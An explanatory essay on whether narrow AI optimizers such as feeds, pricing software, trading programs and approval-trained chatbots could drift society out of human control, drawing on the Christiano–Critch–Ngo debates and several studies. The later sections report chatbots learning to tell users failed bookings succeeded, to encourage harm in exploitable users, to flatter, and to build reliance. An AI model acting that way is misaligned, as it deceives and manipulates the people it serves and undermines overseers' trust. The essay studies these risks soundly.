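|---|---|
| 1a | Software replaces managers first, and the companies abandon banks for digital currencies |
| 1b | Software replaces engineers first |
| 1c | Some banks automate and keep up, and governments demand reports, but countries with looser rules boom |
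| 1d | Bargaining programs built to promote a digital currency set everything off within about a year |

All four versions end the same way, and Critch concludes that changing one company or one program may not be enough. He considers two remedies valuable and arguably necessary. The first is to make sure every system has strong preferences against sidelining or killing people. The second is to reduce the pressure to produce and give companies more cooperative ways of dealing with each other.

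Christiano objected that the first remedy would solve most of the problem. A company whose software served its shareholders could be as automated and efficient as any other, and it would still use its wealth for their benefit, so if the shareholders suffocate, the software has failed to serve them. Critch replied that boards of directors would give up control in stages. Reviewing the software's decisions slows a company down, so each board reviews less, even as it wishes the other boards would stop cutting back. Christiano answered that software that drifts from its owners' wishes whenever they stop checking it is a standard example of misaligned AI.

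Christiano's argument is more convincing than Critch's for very capable systems, because such a system could understand what its owners want and warn them. A narrow pricing program can't do either, because it has no information about what its owner wants beyond the score. The owner can therefore only change the score or switch the program off, and competition affects whether the owner can afford to do so. This makes Critch's second remedy more important for narrow systems than for the systems in his story.

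The machines in the Production Web are not narrow. The management software plans, negotiates and resolves conflicts among employees. In the fast version, the bargaining programs do detective work, run anonymous news sites and start their own AI research, and armed drones visit national leaders to encourage them to accept a disarmament deal. No feed or pricing program can do any of this. But competition can also act as a control loop when the software is simple and people do the planning. A landlord who buys rent-setting software because the building next door earns more with it is already part of such a loop.

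### Pricing programs that stop competing

Pricing software is a good test of the cancelling argument because rival sellers are supposed to push against each other. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market in which two firms set prices at the same time, round after round. Each firm used Q-learning, like the feed in Evans and Kasirzadeh's simulation, but with profit as the reward. A situation here means the prices that both firms charged recently. After every round, the program updates its estimate for the price it has just charged:

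new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

The constant α sets how fast the program learns. The constant δ, which is below 1, sets how much the future counts and therefore the program's horizon. The program usually picks the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries one at random.

The programs learned to charge prices well above the competitive level, though somewhat below what a monopolist would charge, without being instructed to cooperate or having any way to communicate. If one program cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both gradually returned to the high price. Economists call this pattern collusion because the threat of a price war makes it unprofitable to undercut a rival.

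Whether a store gains by cutting prices depends on how quickly its rival responds and how far ahead the store looks. Suppose two stores each earn $10 a day at a high price. A store that undercuts the other earns $15 a day until the rival responds. Both then earn $6 a day for three days before prices recover. If the rival responds the next day, undercutting brings in $33 over four days, compared with $40 for keeping the high price. If the rival takes five days to respond, undercutting brings in $93 over eight days, compared with $80. Software that responds quickly can therefore remove the reward for cutting prices. A program scored only on today's profit would still undercut, because $15 is more than $10.

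Collusion weakened as Calvano and colleagues added firms, but much of it remained with three or four. The main doubt is whether the programs could learn fast enough in a real market, since they typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle. A store that changes its prices once an hour would take more than 11 years to complete 100,000 rounds. But prices began to rise much earlier than that, and a firm could do some of the training in simulation.

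Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for the same effect at German gas stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Two of the researchers describe the method and results in a summary with the same main title, Clark and Ershov's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023). Stations did not announce when they adopted the software, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in four habits:

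- how many times a day a station changed its price
- how quickly it reacted to competitors
- how strongly it responded to the price of crude oil
- how strongly it responded to local weather

They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these habits changed within four weeks. About a fifth of the stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017. Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins (what they earn on each liter above its cost). They therefore based their estimate on how widely each station's brand had adopted the software, since headquarters may have helped pay for it.

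Adoption raised margins by about 15%. In small markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% if all the stations adopted, compared with markets where none did. Better forecasts of demand could also raise margins, but they should also help stations without nearby competitors, which gained much less. Where all the stations had adopted, they became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut by immediately cutting their own prices, as the simulated firms did.

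This is fairly strong evidence that narrow programs can push in the same direction, against customers, instead of canceling out. It is indirect, because the researchers inferred which stations had adopted the software and could not see which product each one used. The harm is also modest. If a station normally earns 8 cents on a liter, a 15% increase adds 1.2 cents and a 40% increase adds 3.2 cents.

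The effect may also be easier to stop than Critch's restaurant group. A 2020 draft by Assad, Clark and colleagues reports that in markets with two stations, margins rose only if both adopted the software. Removing it from one station might therefore be enough to restore competition, although the study did not test this.

Sellers can also come to push prices in the same direction by buying software from the same supplier. Clark and Ershov report that plaintiffs filed more than 20 lawsuits in 2022 and 2023 against RealPage, which makes pricing software for apartment buildings, claiming that the software let landlords coordinate on higher rents. If pricing programs learn to collude on their own, as in the simulations, their owners usually break no law, because most competition law targets explicit agreements.

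### The flash crash of 2010

On May 6, 2010, trading programs with no common goal drove prices down together for several minutes. According to US regulators, quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, a mutual fund company wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts linked to the S&P 500 stock index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. In effect, it used volume as a proxy for how much the market could absorb.

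High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, at first bought many of the contracts. But they never held more than about 4,000, so they soon had to sell, often to each other. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the official finding that in about 15 seconds they traded 27,000 contracts, 49% of the total volume, and ended up with only about 200 more than before. Under the 9% rule, those 27,000 trades required about 2,400 more sales. The proxy rose because contracts were changing hands quickly, even though few buyers wanted to keep them.

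After 13 minutes, outstanding buy orders had fallen below 1% of that morning's level. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Prices stabilized when trading resumed, and the contracts had regained nearly all of their value 23 minutes later. Some individual stocks and funds kept falling for a while. In the 20 minutes around the pause, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from their level moments before. The selling program kept running for several minutes into the recovery, according to FOW.

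Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders did not change how they traded as prices fell on May 6. They kept their holdings small, as they had on the three previous days. This had caused no trouble before, but now it helped turn one large sale into a crash. Testing each program separately on an ordinary day would probably not have revealed the danger.

The crash supports the claim that narrow systems can amplify each other, but it is weak evidence for a lasting drift. Prices could recover because many investors had their own view of what the companies were worth. Stopping the fall also didn't require anyone to understand it. CNN Money's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that, the month after the crash, regulators approved a rule that halts trading in a stock for five minutes if its price moves 10% within five minutes. Such a rule would be much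 harder to write for a slow change in what people believe or want.

### Language models trained to win an audience

Systems that optimize different scores can still push society in one direction if the same shortcut raises all of the scores. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether deception is such a shortcut. El and Zou trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts about real products, candidates and news stories. For each subject, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, all played by another language model, each picked the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning version. In a second method, shown in the table below, the model also learned to predict what the simulated people thought of both versions.

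The models had instructions to stay truthful. A separate language model then checked for problems in texts about subjects not covered in training.

| Share of texts with the problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
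| Social media: disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe behavior | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates went up. In one example, the trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. In another, a post about a bombing raised the number of deaths from at least 78 to 80. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which contained much less disinformation after training, even though they won slightly more often.

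The gains in popularity were also small. After this training, Qwen's posts beat the untrained model's 57.5% of the time, and its sales pitches won 50.5%, barely better than chance. The abstract pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, which makes the trade-off look neater than it was, because the gain was Llama's and the extra disinformation was Qwen's. Qwen gained only 2.4 points in votes under the training that produced that increase in disinformation.

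In a test with real people, participants picked the trained Llama's product descriptions over the untrained model's in 520 of 925 choices (56%). This confirms that training made the descriptions more appealing, but not that false claims were the reason. The same language model simulated the audience in all three contests, so the common direction may partly reflect that model's biases. The main experiment trained each model only once, so it can't show whether deception would keep growing as rivals responded to each other.

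Even so, the result resembles the shared push in the model of 10,000 systems. Training added one or two false campaign statements per hundred, which a customer of either model would hardly notice. If every campaign used a model trained this way, the additions would not cancel out, because one party's false statements don't correct the other's.

### How strong is the pressure to compete?

Ngo doubts that competition is strong enough to make organizations do things that harm everyone. He argues that the biggest technology companies have plenty of slack, often as enormous cash reserves. Governments already regulate finance, health care and education heavily to prevent much smaller harms than the ones Christiano describes. Ngo also thinks that innovation, which is hard to measure, drives the economy more than optimizing metrics does. He considers police forces and government departments almost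 immune to over-optimization, and would be happy if public opinion had any reasonable ability to change them. He does expect races to the bottom in some areas, such as addictive news feeds.

Ngo stopped fully endorsing this critique after Christiano clarified his story, but the objections still apply to a scenario about narrow systems.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as measurable. Ngo points out that a company that maximizes revenue growth is more likely to go bankrupt than one that aims for sustainable growth, and that chasing short-term customer retention can lose customers in the long run. Christiano replies that long-term survival, earnings and user numbers are easy to measure too, and that firms succeed by using short-term numbers that lead toward these long-term results. This seems right, but it also makes the proxies less alarming, because a company that wants to keep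 its customers for 20 years has more reason to treat them well than one that counts this week's clicks.

Christiano thinks that some competitive pressures work very slowly. In his exchange with Critch, he imagined an economy where the average participant reinvests 99% of its income, while one group reinvests 95% and spends the rest on things it values. By his estimate, the group's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the share of income reinvested, the loss is smaller, about 31%. A group could therefore keep some of its values at a modest cost, as long as its rivals could not take its property.

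The pressure is much stronger where a small disadvantage makes a business lose most of its customers. A store that charges 1% more than its rivals may lose few regular shoppers, but it could lose nearly all its sales on a website that lists the cheapest offer first. Feeds and search rankings create many such contests, because people mostly look at the top few results. Ngo's point about slack is more convincing about the companies that own the platforms than about the sellers, publishers and campaigns that compete on them.

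Easing competition would not help in every case. In Critch's story, companies do harm because they compete too hard, and the models that El and Zou trained became more deceptive as they learned to win, but the German gas stations did harm by competing too little. A rule that let rivals coordinate might stop publishers from outdoing each other with angry headlines, but it would also allow the coordination that the gas stations' software had already learned.

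## Can systems this narrow steer the long-run future, or does that take a general agent?

Pricing software can add a cent or two to a liter of gasoline, but the companies in Christiano's story also capture regulators, commit extortion and get away with theft. Richard Ngo argued in 2021 that narrow systems could not do these things, and that developers could give better goals to any system capable of doing them. If he is right, narrow systems can cause many smaller harms, but a lasting loss of control requires general agents.

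### Ngo's dilemma

A system learning extortion by trial and error needs to find out which threats lead to an arrest several months later. An arrest may depend on a witness, a bank's records or a prosecutor's priorities, so the system can learn very little about the next attempt from one failure. Police software that hides failures would have to keep them out of surveys and academic studies while people were trying to expose them. Ngo thinks this takes reasoning about as broad as a human's. Because the world is so interconnected, a system that pushes one number to an extreme against inventive opponents has to deal with many things that nobody measures, and a system that can do that is no longer narrow.

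Developers can probably teach a general system goals that are hard to measure. People learn new tasks from a few examples and can follow an instruction as vague as "make the visitors feel welcome", and a system with similar abilities should be able to do the same. It might still learn the wrong goal and deceive its developers, but that is the familiar danger of a misaligned general agent, and it doesn't depend on training with easily measured goals.

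Ngo makes a partial exception for manipulation. Companies can collect a lot of data on what influences people, and the success of a message depends mostly on the reader, not on the rest of the world. Human psychology also changes slowly, so old data stays useful. A narrow system might therefore become very good at manipulating people's emotions even if it could never win an argument.

But Christiano pointed out in reply that his story does not assume narrow systems. In it, people use trial and error because they don't understand how the systems work. They try many and keep those that get good results, but the systems themselves may understand very well what they are doing. Ngo stopped fully endorsing his own critique because of this clarification.

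Clarke also assumes much more than feeds and pricing programs. In Clarke's reading, AI already runs a very large share of the economy, and developers can build powerful systems for easily measured goals but not for others. Clarke's later short summary of the story begins with "many agentic AI systems". Ngo's dilemma therefore doesn't apply to the story Christiano meant to tell, but it is a serious problem for a version in which every system is narrow.

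### Toasters, feeds and A/B tests

Ngo suggested that Facebook's feed weakly steers the future toward political polarization without being an agent. Christiano answered that it does so about as much as a toaster steers the world toward more toast. The feed chooses posts for engagement. Any polarization is a side effect, and a better ranking algorithm would not necessarily cause more of it. Christiano would call it steering if the feed chose posts because of their long-term polarizing effect.

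Evidence from real feeds mostly supports Christiano on this. YouTube's recommendations led heavy partisans toward less partisan videos, and ranking hostile posts lower on X had no measurable effect on how much people used it. If a feed can hold people's attention without hostile posts, it can get better at holding attention without making anyone more hostile.

But the comparison doesn't hold for the quantity the score measures. If developers optimize a feed for watch time, a stronger optimizer will get people to watch more, until they have no time left. The feed steers how people spend their evenings, even if it has no consistent effect on their politics.

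Technology can also do lasting damage without steering. Car engines warm the planet, though nobody designed them to. Whether a system steers matters most when people try to correct the problem. An engine does not adapt to a new law, but a company that has to remove one addictive feature can keep testing until it finds another that works almost as well.

Christiano considers A/B testing much closer to steering, because scaling it up would move the world toward whatever the company selects for. By scaling up, he means testing on more users for longer, and no longer assigning each user to a version independently. This last change is essential, because an ordinary A/B test, like the randomized trials of feeds, misses any effect that reaches both groups equally.

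A/B tests can select strongly for changes in individual people, but hardly at all for changes in a whole society. If one version of a feed made political campaigns nastier, and everyone in both test groups then checked the news more often, the company would see no difference between the groups and have no reason to choose that version. To select for such effects, it would have to give whole towns or countries different versions and wait. There are only about 200 countries, and they differ in many other ways.

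Ngo also doubted that more capable software would reduce people's influence over the future. Google's search engine mostly optimizes easily measured quantities, yet it has given people much better access to information. Machines became stronger than people long ago without taking control of society. Christiano agreed that people may benefit enormously, but pointed out that a machine that replaces muscle serves one long-term goal about as well as another. Automated reasoning may serve easily measured goals better than others, so people with other goals could lose influence even while they get richer.

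### From a hundred days to ten thousand

Christiano agreed that systems like A/B testing could steer the very long run only if their goals generalized. A system trained on short tasks would have to pursue a similar goal over much longer periods. He described several ways in which a system trained to plan 100 days ahead might manage to plan for 10,000:

- It could first acquire money and other resources that are useful for almost any purpose, then use the strategies it already has.
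- It could predict a short way ahead, start again from the predicted situation, and repeat.
- It could work out from known facts which actions would succeed over the longer period.
- Having learned to build plans for a day into plans for a week, it could build those into plans for months and years in the same way.

He also pointed out that the remaining gap might be small compared with what training already covers. A month is about 2.6 million times as long as a second, while two years is only 24 times as long as a month.

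Ngo replied that reducing reported crime over ten minutes has very little in common with reducing it over ten years. He expected developers to train systems on a wide range of instructions, and thought a general habit of following instructions would carry over to long tasks. Such a habit has no special bias toward easily measured goals. Christiano thought a system could just as naturally learn to do whatever the person giving the instructions would rate highly. Ratings are easy to measure, so such a system would fit his story.

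A narrow system can use very few of the items on Christiano's list. A program that predicts clicks could apply its predictions repeatedly, but it can't predict a recession or a new law because it has learned nothing about either. A rent-setting program can make its owner richer, but the owner decides what to do with the money.

Waiting for long-term results to train on is not a practical alternative. The forum user Grue_Slinky, who criticized Christiano's story at the end of the 2010s, pointed out that a quantity can be easy to measure and still provide too little data. For example, economists have at most a few hundred data points for a country's economic output. In ten years, a company can run about 260 two-week tests in a row, but only one test that takes ten years to give a result. Running many tests at once helps measure effects on individuals, but there is only one society to observe.

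Grue_Slinky also doubted that people would keep using an optimizer that gave absurd results. The mathematician George Dantzig, who invented a widely used optimization method, once had a computer plan his diet. It recommended 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the options, and the next plan included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts, he settled for a common-sense diet. One reader answered that Dantzig could simply ignore the computer's advice, whereas newer systems act in the world and make subtler mistakes. A feed's effect on someone's sleep, for example, is harder to spot than an absurd diet plan.

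Ngo also noted that people can judge a system by measures that take too much time or work to use in training. A city might train police software on daily complaint counts but decide whether to keep it after a careful yearly study. Software trained only on the complaint counts never learns to fool the study. Christiano expected this protection to be weaker, because developers will adjust the training until the system does well on those measures too. Once developers do this with the yearly study, it is no longer an independent check.

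### Is there really no agent?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, the rule by which it chooses its actions, if those actions had different effects. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm is an agent if it would set a different price on learning that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

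The simplest example is a mouse with one square to its left and one to its right. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intends 75% of the time and slides the other way 25%. Heading right gets it the cheese 70% of the time, and heading left 30%. If the ice changed so that the mouse slid the wrong way 75% of the time, heading left would be the better choice. A mouse that learns about the change and starts heading left is an agent by this definition.

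Whether a system counts as an agent often depends on whether we include the process that made it. If someone replaced a heater with a cooler, the existing thermostat would keep sending the same signals, which would now be wrong. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues likewise say that in reinforcement learning the finished policy is generally not an agent, but the process that trains it is.

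Suppose people start to close the app when they see an angry post, instead of replying to it. Whether a feed passes the test depends on how much of the operation counts as part of the system:

| System | What happens after the change | Agent by this test? |
|---|---|---|
| A ranker that nobody updates | It keeps using the same rule | No |
| A ranker and its regular retraining | It learns the new reactions and ranks posts differently | Yes |
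| The company that tests versions of the feed | It may also change the score, the layout or the whole product | Yes |

It isn't obvious that the frozen ranker fails to adapt. The model behind X's feed takes a user's recent behavior as input, so the same rule can produce different posts when that behavior changes, without any retraining. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) raises a related objection to the formal version of the test, which separates ordinary variables from "mechanism" variables that describe how the ordinary ones behave. Kenton and colleagues don't define what makes something a mechanism, and a researcher can describe essentially the same situation with or without mechanism variables. The method finds an agent in one description but not in the other.

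Kenton and colleagues also examine a feed design that other researchers had proposed as safe. Its developers would reward the feed for clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of real clicks, so changing the user's opinions would not increase its reward. Kenton and colleagues show that this may not work if the model has learned from past clicks, as is common in practice, because those clicks already reflect how posts changed people's opinions. If people's opinions began to respond differently to posts, the model would make different predictions, and the feed would learn a different policy. They conclude that such a feed can be seen as influencing its users in a goal-directed way.

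That is a weak kind of agency. A retrained feed responds to how it affects people, but it need not plan years ahead or prefer a particular political outcome. Kenton and colleagues mention a much more demanding account of agency by Ngo, which includes self-awareness and planning, and no feed comes close to meeting it.

Even if the software isn't a general agent, the company running it arguably is, because the company as a whole can plan, hire lobbyists and enter new markets, with people doing most of the thinking. This matters in practice because managers, unlike a ranking algorithm, can understand an objection and be held legally responsible.

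### Why people may fail to notice it

In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, the philosopher Barnaby Crook rates systems on eight properties of agents instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. His example is a video recommender trained by reinforcement learning to maximize watch time.

| Property | Meaning | Recommender's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Reliably bringing about certain results | High |
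| Structural coherence | Having parts that work together | High |
| Learning | Changing with experience | Fairly high |
| Flexibility | Adjusting to the situation | Moderate to high |
| Autonomy | Acting without outside prompting | Low to moderate |
| Temporal coherence | Coordinating earlier and later actions | Low to moderate |
| Reflexivity | Reflecting on its own goals and reasons | Very low |
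| Embodiment | Having a body in a physical environment | Very low |

Crook thinks this combination is risky because people recognize agents partly by their bodies and by movement that seems to have no outside cause. A runner who meets a growling dog slows down or takes another path. A recommender has no body and acts only when someone opens the app, so nothing prompts the user to be careful. But it is hard to deal with because it learns, adapts and pursues its score effectively. It can therefore lead people into habits that go against their long-term goals.

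Crook's explanation applies only if a person is harmed by acting against those goals and the system behaves as if its score depended on that. The harm must also depend on the system's agent-like abilities and be worse because the person did not recognize them. Crook finds good support for everything except the claim about recognition. He cites experiments for that claim in which people reacted differently depending on how researchers described a system, but he calls this evidence only suggestive.

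The claim is open to some doubt, because many people know that apps are built to hold their attention and still use them more than they want to. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment on digital addiction, smartphone users voluntarily set limits on their own screen time, so they had evidently noticed the problem. Crook suggests telling users that they are dealing with a partly agent-like system. A platform could easily test this by showing the notice to a random half of its users and comparing how long each half stays.

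His example also fits some feeds better than others. Training a recommender on total watch time rewards it for coordinating its recommendations. A recommender that only predicts reactions to single posts has no such incentive, so it should get lower ratings for goal-directedness and temporal coherence.

### Chatbots trained for approval

Companies have good reasons to build broader systems. A commenter on Clarke's post argued that many organizations will want general systems because long-term planning on open-ended problems brings large economic, political and military gains. A chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings already combines broad skills with an easily measured goal, which Ngo's dilemma made seem unlikely.

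*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what such training can do. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. The researchers then trained the chatbot on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, collected new ones, and repeated the process.

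Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. The chatbot learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed, since they couldn't see the error. It also learned to encourage drug use and violence in simulated users who rewarded it. In one experiment, only 2% of the users gave high ratings to harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognize them from their background descriptions and continued to give the others appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model.

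The attempted fixes helped only partly. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by bringing up the weather at their destination.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that general systems will have good goals just because developers can teach them. The original chatbot had already learned to avoid harm, which is hard to measure, and training on ratings undid much of that. This took hardly any planning, since most of the training covered conversations of one or two turns. The researchers tried up to ten steps, but the training became unstable and the chatbot did not become significantly more harmful.

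The main weakness is that the users were simulated. Williams and colleagues call one of the four settings unrealistic, because users who took up a harmful habit had a good experience and then rated the chatbot more highly. The experiment shows what a chatbot will learn if some users reward manipulation, but not how many real people would reward it.

OpenAI had a milder problem of this kind with real users in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, excessively flattering. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that it believed this and other changes had together weakened the training signal that kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but users in A/B tests seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update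 and began withdrawing it three days later. The A/B tests were a poor check because, like the new reward, they mostly measured whether users liked the answers at the time.

### What happens in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs that chatbots weaken people's control over their own lives. They had language models classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. The classifiers assessed the risk that users would come to hold false beliefs, leave moral judgments to the chatbot, or let it make their personal decisions.

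A severe risk of false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, about one in 1,300, and the other two severe risks were rarer. If people held 100 million such conversations a day, about 76,000 would carry that risk. Personal subjects were much riskier than technical ones. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

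Signs of actual harm were less common. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief. In 0.018%, they had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message that Claude had written for them and regretting it at once. These figures probably miss many cases, because people rarely come back to tell a chatbot that its advice was bad. The classifiers were also imprecise. More than 95% of their ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels.

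Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 user-rated conversations. Those with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was below average when people had acted on the chatbot's advice and regretted it, but above average when they had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they hadn't noticed that the beliefs were false.

Ordinary training does not necessarily make the problem steadily worse. Sharma and colleagues also tested a grader, a model that scores answers during training, which Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had it choose among up to 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts. Choosing from more answers didn't change the share of harmful ones much. The grader did not push the chatbot toward taking over people's decisions, as raw user ratings might, but it did not reliably discourage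 this either.

The share of rated conversations with at least moderate risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't tell whether the chatbot changed, people became more willing to confide in it, or different people began to leave ratings. The trend is therefore weak evidence that training for approval caused the rise.

### Advice that people stop checking

A chatbot can also get higher ratings if its users come to rely on it. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an advisor that can act only by talking. Let r be the share of a person's decisions that follow the advice. After each message,

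new r = (1 − δ)r + η(1 − r),

where η is how strongly the message builds reliance and δ is how fast reliance fades. In each round, the advisor's reward is the person's approval, and the model assumes that people who rely on it more also approve more.

The advisor can either give the most helpful answer or a slightly less helpful one that builds reliance. In Oberman's example, the less helpful answer immediately lowers approval by 0.1 points. If the person starts with no reliance, it also raises r by 0.01, which adds 0.01 points of approval in every later round. Reliance doesn't fade, and approval in each round counts for 95% as much as in the round before.

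In a 15-round session, a first message that builds reliance gains at most 0.097 points in later rounds, less than it loses at the start. In a 16-round session the later gain is 0.102 points, which is enough to make building reliance worthwhile. If the relationship never ends, the formulas imply that the best strategy is to build reliance for 64 rounds, until the person follows the advice in about 47% of decisions, and then always give the most helpful answers.

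A safety check at launch would miss this, because each message is harmless by itself and the person's reliance is still low. Oberman finds that two measures help. A fixed cap on the advisor's influence limits how much control the person can lose in the future. Erasing the advisor's memory and resetting the person's reliance to zero often enough removes the incentive to build reliance. Neither measure undoes the effects of earlier advice.

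The advisor in this model needs a long horizon but little understanding of the world. Oberman compares the process to a driver who stops checking the directions because they are usually right, and a year later can't work out the route alone. Even a narrow navigation app could have this effect on driving, while a chatbot could have it on work, money and relationships at once.

The model contains no data, and its exact numbers depend on values chosen for illustration. It also leaves out people who use advice as information to make their own plans, such as a driver who guesses from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead. It is also uncertain whether developers will train chatbots for the necessary patience, given how unstable longer training was for Williams and colleagues. But A/B tests that favor versions with more returning users could select for reliance without that training.

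### What narrow systems can do on their own

Narrow systems can cause only some of the harms in Christiano's story, those that provide quick feedback a company can collect repeatedly. The other harms depend on rare events, long delays and opponents who change their tactics.

| Part of the story | Can narrow systems do it alone? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Customers get hooked or overcharged | Yes | Each sale or visit gives feedback |
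| Complaints fall because complaining gets harder | Yes | Testing page layouts is enough to find one that discourages people |
| Police failures stay out of independent studies | No | It takes a plan against investigators whose methods are not in the score |
| Companies capture regulators or get away with extortion | No | Feedback is rare and late, and the opponents adapt |
| Advisers convince investors of an impact they never had | Probably not | It takes a believable explanation for each client, which a chatbot could write |
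| Millions of optimizers resist reform | Only indirectly | Owners may defend profitable systems, and the public may depend on them |

Narrow systems can therefore change habits, prices and the information people see in ways that may last for decades, but they can't deliberately resist people who want to change society's direction. Clarke gives five reasons why society might get stuck. Four could apply even if every system were narrow, because they concern people's incentives, uncertainty and dependence on the technology. The other, that AI systems themselves might oppose reform, needs something closer to a general agent.

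Loss of control is therefore still possible without a general AI agent, but only if people and companies supply the long-range planning or fail to act. Chatbots could change this, because they can explain, persuade and adapt in ways that a feed can't. Developers might train a chatbot on approval as simply as they train a feed on clicks, but the chatbot would not be a narrow system.

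## Would people notice the drift and correct it?

A feed or a pricing program doesn't stop its owner from switching it off, so a harmful drift can continue only if people fail to notice it or fail to act on it. They might be unable to see the harm, or they might see it but be unable to stop using the system unless others do too. The people who profit might defend the system, and everyone else might have come to depend on it. Recommender systems are a good test of these explanations because the public has worried about them for years and several courts ruled on them in 2026.

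### Who can see the harm?

Meta noticed some of the drift early, according to *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), a ruling by New Mexico's First Judicial District Court in the state's lawsuit against the company. An internal presentation from August 2022 reported that 18.3% of the teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed signs of problematic use, and that 7.4% used it at hours that probably reduced their sleep. In 2019, Meta's staff had found that 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers" (adults who win children's trust in order to abuse them) were teenagers. A 2020 presentation had arrows from "Fewer Notifications" to fewer sessions and less time spent, so staff also knew that one possible fix would reduce use.

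Parents and teachers could see only that teenagers were doing worse. Major depressive episodes among young people in New Mexico more than doubled between 2013–14 and 2022–23, but social media is just one possible cause, and the court heard evidence about others, including poverty, gun violence and isolation. Mike Masnick argues in Techdirt's *New Mexico Judge Appoints Himself Meta's New Product Manager* (2026) that most research finds little sign of inherent harm and that the judge, Bryan Biedscheid, simply picked the side he found more credible. Researchers do disagree, but Biedscheid didn't have to work out Meta's exact share of the damage, because it was enough that the company had been a substantial factor.

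Ngo expects automation to make such problems easier to see. Today, economic planners can't observe many of the variables that matter. Automated firms would record far more, and software could search the records. Ngo doubts that people would understand so little of the economy that they missed a disaster, as Christiano's scenario requires.

The evidence from feeds partly supports him. Instagram's records let Meta count teenagers who were awake too late, which no school could have done. But the records belonged to Meta. Biedscheid ordered the company to maintain its data-access programs for outside researchers and let university boards, not Meta, decide who qualifies. This may be the part of his ruling that most helps people notice a drift, though even complete records may not reveal an effect that reaches everybody at once.

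### People who want everyone to quit

People can also see a problem clearly and stay stuck in it. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) studied this with more than 1,000 American college students. The researchers asked students how much they would have to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. They also asked what each student would pay, or need to be paid, for all participating students at their university to deactivate together. To encourage honest answers, the researchers told students that they would later draw a dollar amount at random and offer it only to those whose answers implied they would accept.

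*Product market traps in social media* (2026), the researchers' summary for policymakers, gives these averages:

| Four weeks without the app | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment a user needs to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment a user needs if the others are also asked to quit | $39 | $37 |
| What a user would pay for the whole campus to quit | $24 | $6 |
| The same, with nonusers included in the average | $43 | $9 |

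The average TikTok user would pay $24 to have a campus without TikTok, but would need to be paid $55 to give it up alone. Being off TikTok while everyone else is on it is therefore about $79 worse for that user than a campus where nobody has it. For Instagram, the difference is $53. Among users who wished the app didn't exist, fear of missing out was the most common reason for staying, cited by 76% for Instagram and 40% for TikTok.

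Some of the answers are hard to reconcile. Sixty percent of TikTok users put a negative value on having the app on campus, yet only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without it. This may be because four weeks without an app sounds like a pleasant break, but losing it forever does not. The average value for Instagram is negative, even though only 46% of its users put a negative value on it. College students may also fear missing out more than older adults do. Some of the researchers founded Nomo, a company that organizes shared breaks from social media, so they have a stake in the result. Still, only 5% of participants wanted a world without Maps, so the students weren't simply complaining about their phones.

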